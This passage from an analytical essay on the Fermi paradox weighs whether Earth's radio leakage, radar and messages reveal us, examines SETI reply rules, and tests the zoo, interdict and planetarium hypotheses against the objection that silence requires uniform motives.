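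The Deep Space Network figure seems too low. Sheikh and colleagues treat a 400-kilowatt transmitter on a 70-metre dish as equal in strength, within its beam, to a 965-megawatt transmitter radiating in all directions. But Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025), in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, give a value for how tightly such a dish focuses its beam, which implies several hundred gigawatts. With the other assumptions unchanged, the range would be about 2,000 light years at best. Fan and colleagues estimate that the existing Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia could detect a typical 20-kilowatt transmission, with its power spread over a wider band, from about 23 light years.

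Brin answers the claim that we have already given ourselves away by arguing that leakage is millions of times weaker than a deliberate message. The table supports this for ordinary leakage. Range grows with the square root of signal strength, so a signal with 3,000 times the range of mobile phones is about nine million times easier to detect. But radar is as powerful as any message and often easier to notice. In *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2012) calculated that a one-square-kilometre antenna could detect Arecibo from 200,000 light years away if the signal was concentrated in a tenth of a hertz, but from only about 5 light years if it was spread over ten million hertz. A message has to spread its power across more frequencies to carry information, so a plain radar tone can be detected from much further away than a detailed message from the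 same dish.

Radar astronomers also transmit for longer than message senders do. The radar astronomer quoted in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026) has sent more than 85 hours of 450-kilowatt signals over about 20 years, more than twice the total Zaitsev counted for all messages up to 2006. Zaitsev estimated in *Detection Probability of Terrestrial Radio Signals by a Hostile Super-civilization* (2008) that radar had covered 2,000 times as much sky as messages had, for 500 times as long, and concluded that a hostile civilization was a million times more likely to notice the radar.

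Multiplying those two numbers exaggerates the difference. Suppose radar astronomers make a thousand times as many transmissions as message senders, all with the same beam width and duration. Their transmissions cover a thousand times the area and take a thousand times as long in total, but an observer is only a thousand times as likely to catch one, not a million times. If the beams are about equally wide, Zaitsev's figures imply that radar is between 500 and 2,000 times as likely to be noticed. That still supports the point that anyone who wants to ban messages for safety should worry about radar first.

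Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'*, answer that radars point at asteroids, while message senders aim at stars. The roughly Sun-like stars within 100 light years, about 2,000 of them, occupy only about 2% of the patches of sky that a radar beam might light up. So a message may well be the first strong signal our nearest neighbours receive. This answer is weaker for distant observers, because a beam detectable thousands of light years away will cross many stars further out.

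An observer's position and timing matter more than any of these ranges suggest. Fan and colleagues went through 20 years of Deep Space Network schedules and found that its transmissions had covered about 15% of the sky, mostly in a band around the plane of the planets' orbits. An observer watching while Earth and Mars were lined up from their viewpoint had a 77% chance of catching a transmission. For a random observer at a random time, the chance was about two in a million.

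Signs of life are much harder to miss because they are always there, and a large enough telescope could pick them up from anywhere in the Galaxy. Oxygen may have been easy to detect for only about the last tenth of Earth's history, but Cortellesi notes that ozone, which forms from oxygen, would have revealed that oxygen much earlier.

### Suppressing every trace

Cortellesi uses this to restate the SETI paradox. Biosignatures (observable traces of life), pollution, leakage and messages lie on a continuum, with messages at one end as the most effective signal. A civilization that feared discovery would therefore have to suppress all of them. In this version, searching is futile only if every civilization hides all its traces, because a planet is visible unless its inhabitants work to conceal it.

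Cortellesi then takes the cautious policy to what looks like an absurd conclusion. Humans would have to eliminate industrial ammonia and heavy metals from the air, mask their city lights and waste heat, and perhaps release hydrogen and carbon monoxide to make the planet look lifeless. They might even have to smother the vegetation, since chlorophyll has a recognisable spectrum. Cortellesi calls opponents of METI hypocrites because none of them proposes anything like this.

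The charge of hypocrisy is unfair. People lock their doors without bricking up their windows, because a lock is cheap and removes some of the risk. Stopping messages requires almost no sacrifice, while hiding the biosphere would sacrifice everything that hiding is supposed to protect. Cortellesi's argument does succeed against anyone who believes that not sending messages makes Earth safe. It also weakens Zaitsev's explanation of the silence. If other civilizations are only as cautious as humanity, they refrain from sending messages but hide nothing else, and better telescopes should eventually find them.

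### Who should go first?

Even among civilizations that want contact, each might wait for the other to begin. To break this deadlock, Kerins (2020) proposes in *Mutual detectability* that the side with better evidence that the other might exist should transmit, and the other should listen. Both sides must be able to judge who has the better evidence, so Kerins recommends relying on the simplest kind of evidence that both could have.

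The proposed evidence is the transit, the slight dimming when a planet passes in front of its star. Earth passes in front of the Sun only for observers in a narrow strip of sky called the Earth Transit Zone. If we can also see their planet cross its star, each side can compare the two transits. Kerins measures the strength of a transit by the total starlight the planet blocks in a year, leaving out the distance, which is the same in both directions. Relative to Earth's, it is

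*S*/*S*<sub>Earth</sub> = *L* × (*R*<sub>p</sub>/*R*)² × *t*/*P*,

where *L* and *R* are the star's luminosity and radius compared with the Sun's, *R*<sub>p</sub> is the planet's radius compared with Earth's, *P* is its orbital period in years and *t* is the length of the transit divided by Earth's 12.9 hours. If the ratio is below 1, they have better evidence of us than we have of them, and it is up to them to transmit. For planets at a temperature suitable for life, Kerins shows that this happens when *R*<sub>p</sub> is less than about *L*<sup>−1/7</sup>. Around a star with 8% of the Sun's luminosity, the responsibility is theirs if the planet is less than about 1.5 times as wide as Earth.

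The rule covers only planets of suitable temperature that lie in the Earth Transit Zone and also transit as seen from Earth. There may be thousands, mostly around stars dimmer than the Sun because such stars are far more common, so in most cases we should listen and they should transmit. But of the 74 known planets of roughly suitable temperature that Kerins examined, only K2-155 d, about 200 light years away, was in the zone. Its signal is 3.3 times as strong as Earth's, so in this case we should transmit.

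This is a sensible way to decide whom to listen to, but a much weaker reason to transmit, because better evidence makes a transmission more likely to succeed but no less dangerous. Kerins admits that the side responsible for transmitting might still hold back out of fear, but considers universal silence unstable because the two sides' incentives differ. Even after finding one planet to which humanity ought to transmit, Kerins recommends a survey to find planets whose inhabitants ought to transmit to us.

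### The rules on replying

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026) replaced a 2010 version. Under its seventh principle, the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies should consider whether to respond to a confirmed detection and what to say, and "pending the outcome of such consultations, no reply should be sent." The declaration leaves the procedure for these consultations to a separate agreement. The original 1989 declaration did the same, but no such agreement exists yet.

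The clause on replies was contentious. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, report that a 2024 draft strengthened the 2010 wording and an August 2025 draft was milder, before the drafters returned to a plain instruction not to reply. The drafters invited more than 350 people to comment on the August draft, and 30 did. Critics who complain that message senders speak for Earth without its consent could fairly say the same of the drafters, although their rule at least passes the decision to a wider body.

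None of this binds a private sender. The declaration is voluntary guidance for SETI researchers, and Garrett and colleagues explain that its drafters decided against having anyone sign it. It also covers only replies. A footnote excludes messages sent before any detection, which include almost all those humans have transmitted. A music festival with access to a dish can therefore transmit to a star without breaching the declaration, even though an astronomer who finds a signal should wait for the United Nations before replying. Radio licensing still applies, but it exists mainly to prevent interference with other users on Earth. John Gertz, a fierce critic of METI, wants national or international laws with criminal penalties, but Cortellesi considers such laws unenforceable.

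### The evidence from one planet

In *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Wright (2021) warns against extrapolating from humanity, because we would be studying ourselves whether civilizations like ours were typical or very rare. We can learn from humanity that a pattern of behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

No government or scientific body has decided that Earth should be silent, and the official bodies that urge restraint cannot stop stray transmissions. Humans seem to send few messages mostly because they lack money and interest. If fear were the main cause, governments would probably have restricted radar, which is easier to detect than most messages. Cortellesi reports that Gertz proposed a ban on radar transmissions whenever a star within 1,000 light years lies behind the target, but no government has adopted one. Zaitsev's inference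 that other civilizations are silent because they share our caution therefore rests on a doubtful assumption, that caution is what keeps humans quiet.

Earth would also seem quiet to almost any distant observer, whether or not we intend it to. A random observer has about two chances in a million of detecting transmissions from the Deep Space Network, and deliberate messages are rarer still. If the Galaxy contained many civilizations whose transmissions were as brief and narrow as ours, our radio searches so far could easily have missed them all.

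## Could silence hold for every civilization?

Webb objects that explanations based on alien motives need "an unlikely uniformity of motive". If the Galaxy holds a million civilizations, some may well not want to talk, but the paradox remains unless all of them stay quiet. Webb adds that the same problem could arise within each civilization. Developing interstellar communication may take a community of billions of minds, so the Galaxy could contain trillions of individuals, some with enormous power, and every group among them would have to stay quiet too. On Earth, small groups have already sent messages without asking anyone.

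### The history of the objection

Hart made the same point about travel when he rejected sociological explanations. The inhabitants of Vega III might have chosen not to visit Earth in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might have felt differently, and so on for every later millennium. Even if the Vegans never changed their minds, that would not explain why nobody came from Procyon IV or Altair IV. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, quote this passage at length and call the mistake the "monocultural fallacy". The fallacy is to apply an explanation that could suit one culture of one species to every culture of every species in the Galaxy's history.

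Brin's 1983 survey of explanations for the silence used the word "non-exclusivity". Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984) quotes Brin's conclusion that only two hypotheses fit both the observations and non-exclusivity. They were the deadly probes and an "ecological holocaust", in which earlier waves of settlers stripped our part of the Galaxy of its resources. According to *The 'Great Silence'*, an anonymous set of lecture notes on the survey, the underlying assumption is that diversity will prevail unless something enforces conformity.

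Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, follows Brin but defines non-exclusivity by the number of independent causes an explanation needs. A good explanation needs few, and Ćirković calls it "hard" or non-exclusive. A "soft" or exclusive explanation needs many separate causes that all happen to have the same effect. For example, the idea that every civilization destroys itself in its own nuclear war is soft, while the idea that one gamma-ray burst halts evolution across much of the Galaxy is hard. By this definition, uniform behaviour is not a problem if it has a common source.

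### How rare would signalling have to be?

If each of *N* civilizations independently signals with probability *p* > 0, the chance that all of them are silent is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which shrinks as *N* grows.

| Number of civilizations | Value of *p* that gives even odds of total silence | Chance of total silence if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.004% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000007 | effectively zero |

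Webb's point about groups and Hart's point about time make universal silence even less plausible. If a thousand civilizations each contain a thousand groups able to build a transmitter, there are a million chances for someone to break the silence. There are just as many if each civilization instead reconsiders its policy once every thousand years for a million years.

The objection is weak when *N* is small. If there were only three other civilizations, each could have a 20% chance of signalling and total silence would still be slightly more likely than not. Wright and colleagues reply that assuming so few civilizations amounts to saying that intelligent life is rare, which supports Hart. That is nearly right, but Hart concluded that the Galaxy held no other civilizations, which is quite different from it holding three silent ones.

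Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) similarly note in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, the paradox would remain largely unresolved. Out of a million civilizations, ten thousand would be left. But several unreliable causes can explain silence much better together. If 99% destroy themselves, 99% of the survivors are uninterested in signalling, and 99% of the rest are too frightened, then a million civilizations leave an average of one signaller, and a 37% chance of none. This gives some support to a "patchwork solution", in which chosen silence would be only part of the answer. Ćirković and Bradbury suggest in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* that such a solution may be our best option.

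### Would we have noticed an exception?

A single signalling civilization breaks the silence only if we detect it. If each of *N* civilizations signals with probability *p*, and we would detect each signaller with probability *d*, the chance that we find nothing is (1 − *pd*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If a thousand civilizations were all signalling and *d* were 0.0007, we would still have about a 50% chance of finding none.

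The true value could easily be lower. If a thousand civilizations transmitted as Earth's Deep Space Network does, and each had a two-in-a-million chance of its beam crossing Earth at any given moment, there would be a 99.8% chance that none was doing so.

Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, treated the radio search as a volume with eight dimensions, including a signal's position, frequency, bandwidth and repetition rate. They found that the share of this volume covered by the large search programmes was about the same as the share of Earth's oceans that would fit in a hot tub or small swimming pool. That share depends on where they drew the volume's boundaries. Margot and colleagues (2023), in *A Search for Technosignatures Around 11,680 Stars*, concluded that at most about 3 in 10,000 stars within 20,000 light years host a transmitter that their search could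 have detected. This limit also leaves room for many transmitters, up to about three million for every ten billion stars.

This is a good reply to the non-exclusivity objection, but it makes chosen silence less necessary. If we could have missed thousands of beacons, we don't need to suppose that anyone decided against building them. The reply is also weaker at explaining the absence of visitors, since a civilization that settled the solar system would be much harder to overlook than a radio beam.

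### When choices are linked

The calculation also assumes that civilizations decide independently. Suppose that we give a credence *w* to some common cause that silences everyone. The chance of total silence is then

*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>,

which is never less than *w*, however large *N* becomes. Someone who gives a common cause a 10% chance should therefore give total silence at least a 10% chance, even in a galaxy with a million civilizations. The "monocultural fallacy" is not a fallacy if something really does make all the cultures behave alike. But the cause has to work without exceptions. If it silenced 99.9% of a million civilizations, a thousand would still be signalling.

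If civilizations reason alike, signalling is probably rarer, but it is hard to see how shared reasoning could eliminate it. Physics is the same everywhere, and anyone who can build a radio telescope can work out that it might be dangerous to reveal themselves. Perhaps only cautious civilizations survive for long, so that caution evolves repeatedly, as eyes have on Earth. But de Vladar's civilizations usually broadcast occasionally, and Webb remarks that it would take only one to end the silence. The burden and danger of signalling also vary with a civilization's wealth, age and neighbours. Humans share a planet and a biology, yet still disagree about METI after fifty years of argument.

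Silence requires much less agreement among civilizations if broadcasters are destroyed. Ćirković rates deadly probes well on non-exclusivity because a single aggressive civilization could have released them all. Civilizations that keep quiet to survive are still choosing silence, but they don't need similar cultures to make the same choice.

Deadly probes can't recall the signals a civilization has already sent. A civilization that broadcasts in every direction for a century before the probes arrive leaves behind a shell of radio waves a hundred light years thick, which keeps expanding and takes a century to pass any listener, however far away. If one such civilization appears in the Galaxy every thousand years, a shell will be passing Earth about a tenth of the time. The probes could therefore explain a sky that is usually quiet, but they could explain one that is almost always quiet only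 if broadcasters were rarer or died sooner.

### The zoo hypothesis

The remaining candidate is a policy that someone enforces. The astronomer John Ball proposed one, the zoo hypothesis, in 1973. Ball argued that many civilizations would stagnate or be destroyed, while others would keep developing their technology. The most advanced would take control by destroying, taming or assimilating the rest. Humans have similar power over other species, and we set aside wilderness areas, sanctuaries and zoos. Ball suggested that aliens have likewise set aside our region for us. In his account, they don't want us to find them and have the technology to prevent it. In a less pleasant version, the laboratory hypothesis, they experiment on us.

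Webb objects that aliens might have no interest in us. He adds that the hypothesis does not explain why they left Earth alone for the billions of years when it had only single-celled life. Nor does it explain why we see no sign of them elsewhere in the Galaxy, since protecting one planet hardly requires them to stop all other activity. Most seriously, one immature civilization could end the arrangement by contacting us.

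Martyn Fogg's 1987 interdict hypothesis answers the objection about single-celled life. In Fogg's model, civilizations fill the Galaxy before the solar system forms. Expansion then gives way to a long, peaceful era in which knowledge is the most valuable resource. Planets with life are worth more as sources of information than as land, so the civilizations agree to leave them all alone. Fogg estimated that only 0.6% of stars have such a planet, so the civilizations would give up little land. On this account, Earth has been off limits since a visitor found primitive organisms here billions of years ago.

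Webb doubts that truly alien minds could reach such an agreement or maintain it. Stars move relative to one another as the Galaxy rotates, so the Sun might have passed from a region where civilizations enforced the agreement carefully to one where they were lax. Distant members would learn of any breach too late to stop it.

Webb's complaint about uniform motives applies better to Fogg than to Ball. In Ball's version, weaker civilizations don't have to want to leave us alone, because stronger ones can force them to. His version therefore depends on whether anyone could enforce the rule. A distant enforcer, like the hunters in a dark forest, would learn of a broadcast too late to stop the signals already on their way. It would have to be present wherever anyone might transmit, or intercept every signal before it reached us. We might miss a brief signal, but a zoo that relies on that is much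 less secure than the one Ball described.

### Could one civilization set the rules for the Galaxy?

The rule might need little policing if every new civilization grew up with it. Thomas Hair proposed in 2011 that the first civilization could have established such a tradition, since it might have been alone for as long as 300 million years before the second appeared. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, tested whether each civilization could pass the tradition on to the next. If they arise a time *T* apart and a distance *d* from each other, Forgan calculates

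*H* = *c*²*T*² − *d*²,

where *c* is the speed of light. If *H* is positive, a signal from the older civilization can arrive before the younger one is able to receive it, so the younger one develops under the older one's influence. If *H* is negative, the younger civilization forms its own customs first, and the chain breaks.

In a simple model with random times and places, the chain broke repeatedly. In a more realistic simulation with few civilizations, it broke at least once in each of 30 runs, and the results were worse in a crowded galaxy.

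These results may overstate the problem. In the sparse galaxy, Forgan takes an *H* of about 2,000 to mean that the older civilization could signal for 50 million years before the younger one could listen. The paper measures distance in kiloparsecs, and light travels about 307 kiloparsecs in a million years, so the correct figure is nearer 150,000 years. If the simulations contain the same error, their light travels hundreds of times too slowly and the chain breaks far too often. The test also requires each civilization to influence its immediate successor. Forgan acknowledges that a long-lived first civilization could influence many later ones directly, but considers this improbable.

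*The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques* (Forgan, 2016) looks instead at how many separate groups would form. Each simulation places civilizations at random in a ring around the Galaxy's centre. The first to arise leads a group of all the later civilizations its signals could influence in time, and the earliest one left out starts another group. If civilizations last 100,000 years on average and their arrival times have a standard deviation of 100 million years, almost every civilization is on its own unless there are more than 300. Reducing that standard deviation to a million years lowers the number of groups to about three. With 500 civilizations, a single group forms only if they last more than about 250,000 years on average, although the paper's abstract gives the requirement as several million.

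Forgan also concludes that one ancient, long-lived civilization could not unite the Galaxy, but this is hard to accept if that civilization keeps broadcasting. Light crosses the Galaxy in about 100,000 years, so a civilization that broadcast for ten million years could reach every other one that arose during nearly all of that time. A common tradition could therefore spread more easily than these simulations suggest, although new civilizations that heard its rules would not have to obey them. Forgan notes that groups may abandon treaties as their membership changes, and infers that a galaxy-wide zoo would probably have to be imposed by political or military means, perhaps against the wishes of many civilizations. Policing it would be very difficult, because no message or ship could cross the Galaxy in less than about 100,000 years.

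### Rarity or hiding?

Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch (2024) argue that only two options are left, either that technological civilizations are extremely rare or absent, or that they are deliberately avoiding us (Williams, 2024, *After all of this time searching for aliens*). Crawford mentions a third possibility, that space is so big that we should never have expected to see anyone, but rejects it because technological life should transform its surroundings enough for us to notice. His argument is reasonable for civilizations that spread widely, but less convincing for ones that stay at home, because we have searched so little of the sky for signals.

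Crawford thinks it more likely that aliens don't exist. Schulze-Makuch favours the zoo hypothesis, partly because it seems implausible that humanity is so unusual, and partly because of the number of reported unidentified aerial phenomena. The second reason is weak. Schulze-Makuch admits that such reports cannot support a proper scientific argument, and Webb points out that flying saucers would contradict the zoo hypothesis, which says that we should see no sign of the aliens.

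### Quiet and loud civilizations

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson distinguish "loud" civilizations, which expand quickly and visibly change the regions they occupy, from "quiet" ones, which are hard to see. They argue that humanity has appeared surprisingly early, since many stars will last far longer than the Sun and most advanced life might be expected in the distant future. They explain this by proposing that loud civilizations will eventually fill the universe and prevent newcomers from evolving, so anyone like us has to appear before then. Moore (2022), in a review of the same title, considers the paper a significant advance.

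If loud civilizations begin as quiet ones, the model also limits how many quiet ones there can be. Hanson and colleagues estimate that for us to expect even one other quiet civilization in our Galaxy's history, the share of quiet civilizations that turn loud must be below about 1 in 10,000. The number of quiet civilizations is inversely proportional to that share, so a thousand of them would require a share below about 1 in 10 million.

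This is close to Webb's objection, but it concerns expansion rather than messages, so our poor coverage of the radio sky does less to answer it. A common policy against expansion could keep the share that low, but it would have to work in other galaxies too, because the model counts loud civilizations across a great many of them. The estimate depends on loud aliens being the reason we arrived so early. Anyone who thinks no civilization ever turns loud can reject the limit, but then needs another explanation for our early arrival.

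### What could count against a hidden civilization?

Webb's basic objection to the zoo hypothesis is that nobody can test it. It predicts only that we will find nothing. We could explain the lack of fairies in a garden the same way, by saying that they turn invisible when anyone looks. Ćirković calls such explanations "a council of despair", but adds that this does not make them improbable.

A detected signal would refute the claim that everyone is silent, but if we find nothing, we cannot tell whether aliens are hiding or absent. Suppose someone starts with a 20% credence that there are no other civilizations, 5% that there are many and a common cause hides them all, and 75% that there are many and they act independently. If a complete search then finds nothing, the last possibility is practically eliminated. Absence rises to 80% and hiding to 20%, so absence is still four times as likely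 as hiding. This is why Crawford and Schulze-Makuch can draw opposite conclusions from the same silence.

We need evidence about something other than silence to change that ratio. Williams reports that Crawford and Schulze-Makuch hope studies of distant planets' atmospheres will provide it. If most suitable planets turned out to be lifeless, that would favour the explanation that civilizations are rare. If life were common, civilizations could be rare only because of some later step, such as the evolution of intelligence or technology, and the explanation that they are hiding would become somewhat more likely.

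We can also look for what aliens would find hardest to hide. Schulze-Makuch expects that we would eventually see their home worlds even if they could hide their spacecraft, and that sooner or later they would have accidents. He thinks proof might come within 15 years and has bet Crawford a bottle of whisky on it. If better telescopes found nothing, this would count against a version of the zoo hypothesis in which the aliens can make mistakes, but not against Ball's original version, in which they can hide anything they like.

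A hypothesis that aliens are hiding is easier to test when it specifies how they hide. Stephen Baxter's planetarium hypothesis proposes that aliens show us a fake, empty universe. Baxter calculated how much energy a perfect fake would take, and found that even a civilization with the power of a whole galaxy could extend one only to about 100 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Voyager 1 has gone well beyond that without reaching a boundary. The aliens could still be using an imperfect fake that takes less energy, but our instruments might detect its mistakes.
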